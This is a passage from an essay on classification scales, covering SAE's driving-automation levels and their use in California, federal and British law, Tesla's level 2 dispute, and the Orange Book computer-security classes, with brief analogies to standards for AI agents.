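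SAE also specified that a level describes the job the designers gave a person, whether or not the person does it. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep while a level 3 feature is on is still responsible for taking over.

The 2021 edition extended the same reasoning to people outside the car. In an interview with Brooke and Visnic, editors at SAE's magazine group, committee chair Barbara Wendling described a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. If someone in a control centre steers the car around it with a joystick, that person is driving remotely and the car is level 3. If the person sends an instruction that the car carries out, that is remote assistance and the car is level 4. Developers of AI agents could similarly distinguish a person who takes over a task from one who answers a question.

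But people can still misunderstand a precise definition. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), whose members make nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, wrote to SAE's committee about "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" over the line between levels 2 and 3. Eight years after the first edition, the confusion was about whether the person in the driver's seat has to pay attention. The alliance still called J3016 a "critical foundational document" and asked about clearer supporting materials or further changes.

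### The revisions

| Edition | Pages | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | 12 | First six levels, with full definitions only for levels 3 to 5 |
| September 2016 | 30 | Full definitions for the lower levels; "operational design domain" largely replaces "driving mode" |
| June 2018 | 35 | Levels declared nominal and never fractional |
| April 2021 | 41 | Joint text with ISO; remote driving and remote assistance defined |

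Most of the added pages contain definitions, examples and answers to misunderstandings. SAE International described the 2016 changes as substantial but said they preserved the original names, numbers and functional distinctions. The new term "operational design domain" improved on "driving mode", which had suggested kinds of driving, such as motorway cruising, and left out conditions such as weather and time of day.

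The claim that the levels are nominal is harder to accept, because they have an order. Each step up to level 4 gives the system another job, and level 5 removes the limits on where it can do those jobs. On a nominal scale in Stevens's sense, swapping two numbers would lose no information, but swapping 2 and 4 in J3016 would make its phrase "Levels 3 to 5" meaningless. SAE International's 2018 edition does usefully warn that the numbers do not rank features by merit, sophistication or order of deployment, so level 4 is not "better" than level 3.

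The same clause forbids fractions such as 2.5, because the driver either has to watch the road or doesn't. Wendling gave the same reason ("There are no in-betweens!") for rejecting "Level 2-Plus", a label some suppliers use.

SAE International's 2021 edition still seems to be the latest, and a standards catalogue listed it as current in August 2026. A revision of the joint document is under way and began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a page from the German standards institute DIN. Each earlier edition was replaced within three years, but the current one is more than five years old. Working with ISO may have slowed the committee, since each change now has to suit both organizations, and the committee may also have less left to fix.

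### Levels assigned by the manufacturer

The manufacturer assigns a car's level based on how it designed the driving feature to work, not on measured performance. SAE maintains that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A car designed for level 5 stays at level 5 even if it fails on one particular road, and a prototype designed for level 4 stays at level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene.

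This makes sense if people are meant to learn their job from the level. The manufacturer knows whether it designed the car to need a standby driver, and a test drive might not reveal it. If the car made no requests for help during the test, a tester could wrongly conclude that nobody needed to be ready. SAE also avoids the contradiction in the assisted evaluation for AI agents, where a better model can raise an agent's level without any change in the agent's design.

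The drawback is that a level describes what the manufacturer intended the car to do and is not evidence that the car can do it. Two companies could both assign level 4 to their robot taxis, even if one company's taxis stop safely after almost every failure and the other's often stop in a junction. SAE International accepts this limit, since J3016 "imposes no requirements" and does not measure performance. A regulator that wanted to license only safe level 4 cars would need a separate safety test.

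The prototype rule is also a problem for other road users. A level 4 prototype that depends on its test driver to prevent crashes has some of the same risks as a level 2 car, including that a bored driver may react too late. Engineers can use the intended level to identify what the company is trying to build, but the current division of work between driver and system matters more to a city that allows the trial.

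### The request to take over

Level 3 has attracted the most specific technical criticism. The driver may stop watching the road but must respond properly when the car issues a takeover request. In the talk *何のための自動運転？*, which drew on a paper written with Thomas Sheridan, Inagaki (2018) pointed out that a car travelling at 120 km/h covers 333 metres during a ten-second handover. A driver who was reading has to understand the traffic and take control within that distance. It is also hard to relax or concentrate on work if the request could come at any moment.

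Inagaki mainly asked what the car should do if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. In the 2016 edition's basic model, the car makes this request and switches off its automation after an appropriate time, which leaves nobody driving if the driver has not taken the wheel by then.

Inagaki compared this with three alternatives, using levels derived from the 1978 scale. The car could keep driving until it confirmed that the driver had taken over. It could let the driver refuse, in which case it would try to reach a safe stop. Or it could switch off almost immediately after asking the driver to take over at once.

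Suppose cars ask their drivers to take over 1,000 times, and the drivers do so 950 times. In 30 of the other 50 cases, the driver would refuse if the car allowed it, and in 20 the driver would do nothing. The basic model leaves 50 cars with nobody driving. Allowing refusal reduces that to 20, and waiting for confirmation reduces it to none, though some of those cars might still fail to stop safely. Switching off almost immediately would leave more than 50 cars with nobody driving, because fewer drivers would react in time. Inagaki ranked confirmation best, followed by refusal, the basic model and immediate switch-off.

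The best design did not fit level 3 in the 2016 edition, where level 3 relied on a person to handle the failure. Inagaki argued that it did not fit level 4 either, because a level 4 car was supposed to cope without asking for help. But it matched level 4 in the 2014 edition, where the car could ask the driver to take over and would carry on by itself if the driver did not respond. If Inagaki is right, SAE had changed what level 4 meant while saying it had preserved the functional distinctions. A contract that required only "SAE level 4" could then refer to different designs depending on the edition.

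SAE partly addressed this in later editions. Under the 2018 text, a level 3 car may pull over by itself in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear shoulder, and may stop in its lane if the driver ignores a request to take over. Under the 2021 text, a level 4 car may tell its passenger to resume driving near the end of a motorway, provided it can stop safely if the passenger is asleep. Inagaki's preferred design would therefore probably count as level 4 if the car could always stop safely, and as level 3 if it could only sometimes do so.

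The classification gap has mostly closed, but the safety problem remains. J3016 allows a level 3 car to protect an unresponsive driver but does not require it. Wendling argued that the car must deal with urgent dangers itself before handing control to the driver, and said that German law already reflected this. That seems right, and it means legislators had to add a protection that level 3 does not guarantee.

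### Whether the numbers encourage more autonomy

Another objection is that the scale steers innovation towards more autonomy. Because the last of the six levels is called "full", the lower ones look unfinished, and companies may put their effort into more capable cars and neglect other ways to improve transport. Simplifying a vehicle's surroundings, for example with road markings that software can read or separate lanes for slow shuttles, counts for little on the scale. London's Docklands Light Railway has carried passengers without drivers since 1987, and simple technology was enough because its trains have the tracks to themselves.

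SAE's reply is the 2018 clause stating that a higher level is not better. But SAE International's own summary of the first edition advertised "a step-wise progression", and the 2021 edition still uses that phrase to describe what SAE added to BASt's categories. Inagaki suggested that "modes" would have been better than "levels", which might have helped because "modes" doesn't imply a ranking.

It is hard to know how much the numbering influenced investment. Taxi companies had a reason to aim for level 4 before anyone numbered the levels, because removing the driver saves a wage. The objection is more convincing for public policy, where officials may ask when level 5 will arrive before they ask which journeys need automating. The Defense Science Board described the same mistake among military planners, who had turned the 1978 scale into roadmaps. Goujon's plan to move companies to level 4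 agents suggests that a warning in the text would not prevent this mistake.

### Wendling's defence

In the 2021 interview, Wendling called J3016 a convention that "could be other than it is", but added that it was comprehensive and coherent. In Wendling's view, critics could not have these arguments without its framework and language.

Inagaki's criticism is a good argument for having some shared vocabulary, because it depends on SAE's terms for a failure, a request to intervene and a safe stop, and would take much longer to state without them. But NHTSA's scale would also have given critics something to argue about. Inagaki found the problem with level 3 by applying the older automation levels, so critics did not depend entirely on J3016.

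Wendling also said that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public". That is a fair answer to complaints about dense prose, but it conflicts with SAE's own principle that the document should be useful in "law, media, and public discourse" as well as engineering. If SAE wants legislators and journalists to use the levels, their misunderstandings count against the design.

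### Lock-in or good design

The six categories may have survived because they are good, or because too many people now depend on them. Eley, King and colleagues (2024) favour something close to the first explanation in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*. They say the standard began with common technical terms and later added human roles, fleets and remote assistance as the industry learned. SAE published their report, so it is not a disinterested source, but the revisions support their account. The committee could cover remote driving without adding a seventh level because the categories are defined by who does which job.

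Changing the levels also seems to be getting harder. Wendling compared J3016 to a constitution, with other committees writing detailed definitions consistent with it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) has levels for heavy vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), which covers cars that cooperate with one another, relies on J3016's account of the driving task and refers readers to the current version of J3016. A better definition of the driving task would therefore carry over automatically, but if SAE renumbered the levels, every document that mentioned "level 3" would need checking.

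If the six levels had lasted only because they were hard to change, SAE should have been more willing to alter them in 2016, when few laws or products depended on them. It kept all six, which suggests that the committee was satisfied with them. However, Inagaki's reading implies that SAE changed the content of level 4 that year, while later revisions mostly added explanations around the existing boundaries. That pattern would also fit a scale that was becoming harder to change.

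*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, a set of surveys from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, compared SAE's six levels with a proposed alternative for consumers. The alternative had mixed benefits. With both sets of categories, people were best at telling the extremes apart, so the researchers suggested describing a car to consumers as one in which they are either "driving" or "riding". The surveys are evidence against using six levels to describe cars to consumers, but they do not show that engineers would be better off with another scale. Because the alternative did not clearly do better, it is also harder to attribute the survival of SAE's levels to lock-in.

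Engineers could run a similar test by having independent teams, with full access to the design documents, classify the same features using J3016 and an alternative. Researchers could then see which scale produced more agreement between teams and better predicted failed handovers. If the alternative did clearly better and SAE still kept its levels because of the cost of amending laws and manuals, that would be lock-in. It would be a remediable mistake in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense only if the improvement was worth more than the cost of switching.

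Places with no commitment to the SAE levels can also provide evidence about their design. If a legislature wrote its rules from scratch and drew the same boundaries, that would support the design, and different boundaries or no levels would count against it. Scales copied from SAE's don't provide this evidence because they weren't developed independently.

On present evidence, the line between levels 2 and 3 seems well designed, since a driver has to know whether to watch the road. The case for exactly six levels is weaker. The scale is about who does the driving, but level 5 differs from level 4 only in the conditions under which the car can drive itself. A committee starting today could reasonably classify operating conditions separately. The records of the current revision may show whether members considered that change, and whether they objected to the idea or to the difficulty of making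 it.

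## Driving levels in law and marketing, and Britain's choice to do without them

SAE designed its levels as a vocabulary, but California uses them to decide which companies need a permit, and NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, uses them to decide which crashes companies must report. The line between levels 2 and 3 matters a great deal under both sets of rules. British lawmakers could have used the same levels but left them out of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

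### Permits in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines an autonomous vehicle in its rules for trials on public roads, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, as one that can drive in its intended conditions without a person controlling or monitoring it. The vehicle must also be "capable or designed with the goal" of meeting SAE's definition of level 3, 4 or 5. The rules cite the April 2021 edition of SAE's J3016. An older version of the rules added "as may be revised", but the DMV proposed deleting those words in its 2025 draft, and the current text omits them.

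A company whose car meets the definition takes on duties that a company selling a level 2 feature does not have. The DMV summarized them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), when it adopted the current rules on 28 April. The company must test with a safety driver before it tests without one, and cover 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. It must submit a safety case, answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and order its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of being told to. Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

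The levels let the DMV write such rules briefly, and an engineer who knows a car's level can tell which forms to file. Under *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the companion rules for commercial use, every applicant reports its test miles, crashes and hard braking. An applicant at level 3 also reports failures that stopped the system from driving reliably, which meant a person had to take over. At levels 4 and 5, the applicant instead reports each time a vehicle got stuck, since there may be nobody on board to move it.

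### Crash reports to the federal government

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For level 2 systems, companies must report only the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. For levels 3 to 5, they must also report many minor ones. NHTSA widened the difference in 2025, when it stopped requiring level 2 reports just because a car was towed.

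This division let NHTSA ask a few robot-taxi companies about nearly every collision without also collecting reports of every minor crash from the far larger number of ordinary cars with level 2 features. But it makes the two totals hard to compare. If a level 2 fleet and a level 4 fleet each had 100 crashes, ten of them serious, the level 2 total might be ten and the level 4 total close to 100. A reader who compared the totals would think the level 4 fleet was much more dangerous.

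### Tesla's level 2 car

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software can follow a route through a city, turning at junctions and stopping at traffic lights. In letters that became public in 2021, Tesla told the DMV that the software was level 2 because the driver had to supervise it throughout. Tesla therefore needed no permit for owners to use it on public roads, while a company testing a robot taxi on the same streets needed one even with an employee in the driving seat ready to take over. The DMV accepted Tesla's classification at first, then told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering.

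Tesla had a good argument under J3016, where a feature's level depends on the job its designers gave the person. In an example from Philip Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a car that crosses the United States without any help from its driver is still level 2 if the manufacturer meant the driver to supervise. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, calls this the "Level 2 Loophole". Many state laws cover levels 3 to 5 but not level 2, so a company can avoid them by involving a person and saying that the person is responsible. A company could remove the steering wheel, have one employee watch ten cars remotely, and still argue that the cars were level 2.

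The DMV's current rules narrow this gap. They drop an older clause that expressly excluded driver-assistance systems, and they cover cars that are "capable" of level 3 as well as those designed for it. They also let the DMV judge a car's level from any relevant information, including news reports. But J3016 provides no test for a level, so the DMV would have to decide what "capable" means. A supervised car that goes a month without needing help might be capable of level 3, or it might have driven only in easy conditions. A company that disagreed with the DMV could point to its design intent, which J3016 relies on.

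California had more success challenging Tesla's product names. In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had broken state law, and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. It also stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and the DMV dropped the threat in February 2026. The case took more than three years and changed what Tesla called the software, but not its level or what owners could do with it.

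### Level 2+ and Level 2++

Carmakers have their own labels for cars like these. "Level 2+" usually means a system that does more than hold its lane and its distance from the car ahead, and "Level 2++" one that can also handle city streets. Neither label has an official definition, and SAE's ban on such labels has had little effect. In July, Partridge (2026) published a trade article titled *Why L2++ might be the bridge between hype and reality*. In August, Huang (2026) reported in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* that the industry was concentrating on Level 2+ systems that mimic level 3 performance.

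Companies can use the plus sign in these labels to market a car as more capable than its official level. Because the car is still classified as Level 2, the driver remains responsible and the permit rules don't apply to the company.

In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman proposed a legal definition of Level 2+ that would cover any level 2 feature that can change roads at a junction or interchange. A feature that can turn left at a crossroads or take an exit ramp would qualify, but one that only follows a single road would remain level 2, even if it can change lanes. Lawmakers would regulate Level 2+ in the same way as level 3.

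The advantage of this rule is that a passenger can check whether a car falls under it without knowing what the designer intended. A company could still stay below the threshold by removing the turns, but it would then be selling a less capable car. The main weakness is that the rule is only loosely related to the danger. Staying attentive is probably harder in a car that steers itself along one motorway for three hours than in one that makes a few turns on the way to the shops. Koopman acknowledges that plain level 2 cars have also been in fatal crashes, including some that drove under lorries crossing the road, and would address these with driver-monitoring cameras and limits on where the feature works.

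In a 2022 post, Koopman argued that no government should write the J3016 levels into safety regulations, partly because the standard doesn't require a feature to switch itself off outside the conditions it was designed for. Two years later, Koopman proposed an extra level because the bills before American legislatures already used the existing ones, and adding to them looked like the quickest way to get better oversight. This is an example of lock-in, since Koopman had a detailed alternative ready but judged that amending the scale was more likely to succeed than replacing it.

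### The job that level 2 leaves to the driver

The boundary matters more because people are bad at supervising cars. Canellas and Haga, who had studied automation in aviation and military operations, argued in 2020 that level 2 gives drivers a job they are bound to do badly. The car controls steering and speed, leaving the driver mostly to watch for rare failures. Engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep this up for long. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to someone whose teammate has all the instructions for an assignment and may stop at any moment without warning. The other person must then finish the work at once and take all the blame if it goes wrong.

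Better software can make supervising a car harder. Koopman imagines one car that stops at only half of all stop signs and another that has stopped correctly at 999 in a row. The driver of the first car will keep a foot near the brake. The driver of the second will probably have stopped checking by the time the car runs the thousandth.

Canellas and Haga argued that this research matters legally because courts can hold a designer liable for an accident if scientists already knew that leaving out a precaution tends to cause such accidents. After Walter Huang died in a Tesla crash in 2018, the company said the crash could have happened only if he had not been paying attention. Canellas and Haga replied that decades of research had predicted that kind of inattention, so drivers were not solely to blame.

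Their argument is strong on foreseeability, but it is less clear how much the levels are to blame. SAE didn't tell anyone to build level 2 cars, and carmakers would have combined lane keeping with cruise control under any classification. The levels did more harm as a legal category. Level 2 was the highest level that many states allowed without formal regulation, so companies that wanted to avoid regulators had a reason to leave the monitoring to the driver.

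The evidence also didn't show how dangerous level 2 was overall. Canellas and Haga cited six fatal crashes involving automated vehicles, five of them in Teslas at level 2, but had no crash rate. NHTSA's later reports didn't provide one because, as Koopman noted in 2022, the order covered crashes but not miles driven. Koopman thought that level 2 features were at best neutral for safety, and that companies with favourable data would have published it.

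### What owners believe

Many owners treat level 2 cars as if they were at a higher level. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers, published a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. It found that 53% of people with General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

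All three systems are level 2, so their official level can't explain why users of one were more than four times as likely to overtrust it as users of another. Design and advertising probably account for much of the difference, since Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and ProPILOT Assist did not at the time. The buyers may also have differed to begin with.

A system's name alone seems to affect what drivers think is safe. In 2019 the same institute asked more than 2,000 drivers about five systems, giving only their names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with about a third or fewer for each of the other names. Because the drivers had only the names to go on, the result is weak evidence of how experienced owners behave, but it supports California's decision to pursue the name separately from the level.

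When two British law-reform bodies consulted on automated driving, they found that people differed considerably over what each level covered, even if they worked in the field. Many had read SAE's one-page chart instead of the 41-page document behind it. A common mistake was to think that only a level 5 car can finish a trip without human help, although a level 4 car can do so if the whole trip is within its design conditions.

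### The British test

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission set out their proposals in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), after three rounds of consultation and more than 350 meetings. They borrowed several of SAE's concepts, including the operational design domain, and used the levels to compare foreign laws. But they did not tie any of their legal tests to a level. They wanted a regulator to verify what the car could do, whereas SAE's levels are based on what its designer intended.

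The British proposal set a single threshold. A feature is self-driving if it can drive safely and legally even when nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The company submits a safety case, and a public authority decides whether each feature passes. One car might have a motorway feature that passes and a city feature that doesn't.

Responsibility changes at the same line. While an authorized feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", whom prosecutors can't charge if the car speeds or runs a red light. The company that obtained the authorization answers to a regulator for such offences, and the insurer compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. The user-in-charge keeps the duties that don't involve driving, such as buying insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. If a feature needs nobody in the driving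 seat, a licensed operator oversees the trip.

A self-driving car may still ask its user to take over, but the request must include signals that the user can see, hear and feel, and it must leave enough time to understand the traffic. If the user doesn't respond, the car must reduce the danger, at a minimum by making a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. The user becomes the driver again when the time runs out, whether or not they have taken the wheel.

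Suppose the authority has accepted a ten-second period for handovers, and a car asks its user to take over. The company is responsible if the car runs a red light six seconds later, but after fourteen seconds the user is responsible unless the system caused the problem. Inagaki had objected that the basic level 3 design could leave nobody driving. The British proposal requires the car to keep protecting people after the handover fails and specifies who is legally responsible at each moment.

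This test falls between SAE levels 3 and 4. It is stricter than level 3, where SAE expects the user to notice an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, and steer to the side of the road without a request from the car. The Law Commissions considered this unrealistic because even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake when a tyre bursts. The test is more lenient than level 4 because the safety case may rely on the user responding to a clear request.

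The commissions also declined to separate level 3 from level 4, because the safe stop that SAE expects at level 4 can be a stop in the lane, which some level 3 cars can also make. To set different rules for the two levels, a legislature would have had to define the difference more precisely than SAE did.

France's rules for level 3 cars adopt SAE's assumptions about the user along with the level. They require the user to take over immediately to let an emergency vehicle pass or to obey a traffic officer, even if the car hasn't asked them to. A user who is deaf or has loud music on may not hear the siren. The Law Commissions warned that lists of situations like these may be based on what the software can't do rather than on what an inattentive person can do, and that companies could use them to blame users for the software's failures.

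### How far this avoids the boundary problem

If a company selling a car like Tesla's in Britain wants to tell customers that they may stop watching the road, it has to seek authorization and accept responsibility for the driving. Otherwise the customer remains the driver, and the commissions proposed making it a crime to market the car as self-driving or to mislead drivers about the need to pay attention. In California, by contrast, Tesla could call its software both Full Self-Driving and level 2, and the DMV had to bring a separate case about the name.

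The incentive to stay below the line remains. A British carmaker can still sell a system that drives through towns under supervision, provided the system passes the ordinary vehicle approval process. Its customers will have the same tedious monitoring job and will be legally responsible when they do it badly. The commissions hoped that the right to let users do other things would give companies a commercial reason to cross the line. Whether it does will depend on how much buyers will pay for that freedom and how much the safety case costs.

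The simple test also leaves many hard questions to officials. The commissions left the required level of safety to ministers as a political judgement, because some people they consulted would accept cars slightly safer than human drivers and others wanted them to be much safer. Regulators must also decide how long a handover should take. An international regulation for slow motorway driving sets a minimum of ten seconds, but the commissions found no reliable evidence for a general figure. They expected each company to argue for a handover period in its safety case, and the authority to publish guidance as it learned more. They also wanted to ban sleeping and handheld phone use at first, through secondary legislation, so ministers could lift the bans without a new Act.

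A company therefore knows less in advance than it would under a rule based on levels. An engineer can look up the definition of level 3 in an afternoon, but may need months of discussion with the authority to learn whether a particular stop in a motorway lane is safe enough. But officials can correct the uncertain details as evidence arrives, without changing the distinction that drivers need to understand.

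Lawmakers could treat AI agents similarly. They might ask whether a company may let its agent pay refunds without human review, and hold the company responsible for every refund paid that way. If the agent asked a manager to approve a payment, responsibility would pass to the manager only if the request came with enough time and information to judge it. An "approve" button that the manager clicks without reading the request would not meet that condition, whatever the agent's level.

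Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 and kept the main features of the proposal, including the user-in-charge and the marketing offences. The Act says a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. To pass the self-driving test, a vehicle must be designed to travel that way and be capable of doing so safely and legally, so the maker's intention alone is not enough. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

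The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. In June 2025 it said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme in the Act, and start the full system in the second half of 2027. Regulators and courts therefore have almost no experience of applying the self-driving test, whereas California has already had a dispute with a large carmaker over its rules.

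## The Orange Book's security classes, 1983 to 2002

The US government wrote a scale of computer security into its rules for federal agencies. The scale came from the Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book after the color of its cover. The department published it in August 1983 and reissued it with some revisions in December 1985. Its seven classes ran from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest, and by 2002 the government had replaced all of them.

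### A scale for shared computers

Military and intelligence agencies used to do classified work on computers in locked vaults. By 1970 they were moving to machines that many people shared, and the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same one. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes a decade of research projects that tried to build such systems for the government. In the late 1970s the Pentagon official Steve Walker changed the strategy so that the government would publish criteria, commercial firms would build their ordinary products to meet them, and a new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) would rate the products.

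Lipner knows this history first-hand but is not a neutral source. He reviewed the Orange Book before publication and worked for Digital Equipment, a computer maker that later cancelled a high-security product because too few people wanted it. The table shows what each class added and Lipner's count of evaluations from 1984 to 1998, which includes repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | Main addition | Evaluations |
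|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for systems that failed to reach a higher class | Not counted |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Each user is individually accountable | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, and a more carefully structured system | 6 |
| B3 | High resistance to break-ins | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | 4 |

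### What C2 and B1 required

Most of the evaluations were at C2 or B1, which the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) defines. At C2, each person logs in individually, and a protected log records logins, file openings, deletions and operators' actions, with the time, the user and whether the action succeeded. Users can grant or refuse a single named person access to a file. The system must also prevent anyone who receives reused storage from reading what the last user left there, a requirement called object reuse.

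C2 also required some evidence that these features worked. Testers checked that the features worked as documented and looked for obvious flaws. The vendor supplied a user guide, an administrator's manual, test records and a description of its approach to protection.

B1 kept C2's requirements and added labels, such as Secret, to files and to the programs that act for users. Under its rules, called mandatory access control, a program could read files at or below its own level but write only to files at or above it. Even if a spy tampered with a program that handled Secret files, the program couldn't copy their contents into an Unclassified one. Under C2, a file's owner decided who had access, so a careless officer could let anyone read a secret plan.

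B1 also required much closer scrutiny. A team of experts had to analyse the system's source code and design documents, and the vendor had to remove or neutralize every flaw they found. The vendor also had to supply a formal or informal model of the system's security policy.

### What the classes assumed

Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that the classes were explicitly meant for stand-alone computers, although many of the book's authors, including Schaefer, thought the principles would extend further. The main goal was secrecy. The 1985 edition added a phrase about its "particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data", according to *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a list of the differences between the two editions.

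Businesses often had priorities other than secrecy. A bank may worry less about a clerk reading an account balance than about a clerk changing it. In 1987 the researchers Clark and Wilson described a security model for preventing improper changes to data, but a computer designed to follow it might not have qualified for any useful Orange Book class.

The classes also bundled security features with assurance, the degree of confidence that the features work. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) illustrates the difference with two painted picnic tables that look identical and seat the same number of people, but one will last longer because it is made of treated timber. A bank that wanted C2's features and an expert study of the source code had no class to ask for, because that scrutiny began at B1, which also required labels.

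### Disputes between evaluators and vendors

An early draft, published in May 1982, gave examples of systems that might meet each class. The examples for C2 were add-on products that customers could already buy for IBM mainframes. The example for B3 was a version of the Multics operating system that nobody had finished because its funding had collapsed in 1976. The centre dropped the examples from later drafts, so its evaluators had to interpret the requirements without them.

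The draft had listed IBM's access-control product RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 the evaluators surprised IBM by rating it C1. People at the time blamed the object-reuse requirement, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the machines too much. A competing product met the requirement and received C2 at about the same time, so Lipner thinks IBM should have seen the problem coming.

Other disputes came from the wording. C2 required controls on "named objects", such as files and programs, but vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether these included the channels programs use to exchange messages. Their online forum collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". By the mid-1980s evaluators were also demanding detailed design documents for C2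 and B1 systems, well beyond the short descriptions in the Orange Book, and vendors hired people to write these documents, which their own developers didn't use.

The same could happen to an agent standard that refers to "consequential actions". The Orange Book came from a group of people who had worked together for years and understood one another's terms, but other people had to apply those terms. SAE's committee dealt with similar misunderstandings by revising J3016 three times. The Orange Book's text did not change after 1985, and the official answers accumulated in a separate set of interpretations.

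### "C2 by '92"

The centre's staff expected vendors to start at C2, use B1 as "training wheels" for mandatory access control, and then build the more secure systems the military wanted. By 1990, evaluators had completed 12 evaluations at C2 and rated three products B1. Only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. IBM built a B2 version of the operating system Xenix, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

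Few customers wanted the labels, which were of little use to companies. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military email, a system built on these rules proved almost unusable. Strictly applied, the rules would stop someone working at the Secret level from sending even a harmless sentence to an Unclassified mailbox. Designers could exempt trusted programs, but doing so undermined the mathematical argument for the rules.

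The government therefore focused on C2. NTISSC's *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), from a federal committee on computer and telecommunications security, gave federal agencies and their contractors five years to bring shared computers up to at least C2. It covered computers whose users had different rights to see classified or sensitive information. People called the goal "C2 by '92". Agencies could make exceptions if the change would cost too much, be technically unsound or delay important work, but had to justify them in writing.

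By the end of 1992 evaluators had completed only 30 evaluations across all classes. The annual number peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline. The policy still got agencies to buy rated products, because most large vendors had their standard operating systems rated at C2 and agencies could hardly avoid them. Making compliance this easy probably helped, because the American government enforced its purchasing rules less firmly than Britain did, according to Smith's *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*.

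One reason for the small numbers was that the centre at first did every evaluation itself. Its staff commented on a product during development, analysed the design in depth, and then tested the finished system and tried to break into it. Vendors usually began selling the product during this last phase, so their first customers bought it before it had a rating. The centre later let vendors of C2 and B1 products keep a rating through upgrades without a complete new evaluation. A similar arrangement would be useful for agents that change every month.

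### Networks and databases

As offices connected their computers, the centre published separate volumes explaining how to apply the classes to networks and databases. The network volume came out in 1987 and had a red cover. The National Research Council found that the volume's section on rating whole networks had little relevance to real networks, which usually mixed products from several makers. An appendix on connecting rated products safely had not proved very useful either.

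In 1991, none of the computers that the centre had rated had been evaluated with network software, although buyers would connect many of them to networks. Installing the software formally voided the rating and added unevaluated code to a sensitive part of the system. Buyers also started asking for entire networks to be "B1", although the class described a single product.

The evaluators had this problem themselves. They ran their forum on a B2-rated computer, but its operating system lacked many of the network features they wanted, so the programme kept its website on a different machine, according to the Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1998).

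### Europe separates features from assurance

The American centre evaluated only American vendors' products, which encouraged other countries to write their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined their work in the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which the European Commission published in 1991.

ITSEC gave a product one rating for its features and another for assurance. The 1990 draft had ten sets of features. Five roughly matched the Orange Book classes from C1 to B3, and the others covered matters such as protecting data from improper changes and keeping a system available. Assurance ratings ran from E0 to E6, with E2 requiring about as much scrutiny as C2 and E3 about as much as B1. The bank that wanted C2 features and B1 scrutiny could now ask for that combination. A vendor could also write its own list of security claims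 for evaluators to check.

This freedom made products harder to compare. A vendor could offer excellent access controls but no log, and a buyer who looked only at the assurance rating might not notice. Evaluators might also have to study an unfamiliar combination of features for each product.

Vendors nevertheless preferred ITSEC. Smith counted 242 products evaluated under the American, European and later international criteria between 1984 and 1999, and ITSEC accounted for most of the evaluations from 1993 onwards. Under ITSEC, vendors didn't have to add features their customers would never use, and commercial laboratories did the evaluations, which avoided the queue at a single government centre. A vendor told Smith informally that a B1 evaluation had cost $2.5 million, while the usual estimate for a roughly comparable ITSEC evaluation was $1 million. Vendors were also partly compelled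 to use ITSEC, because Britain required ITSEC ratings for products it bought.

### The move to the Common Criteria

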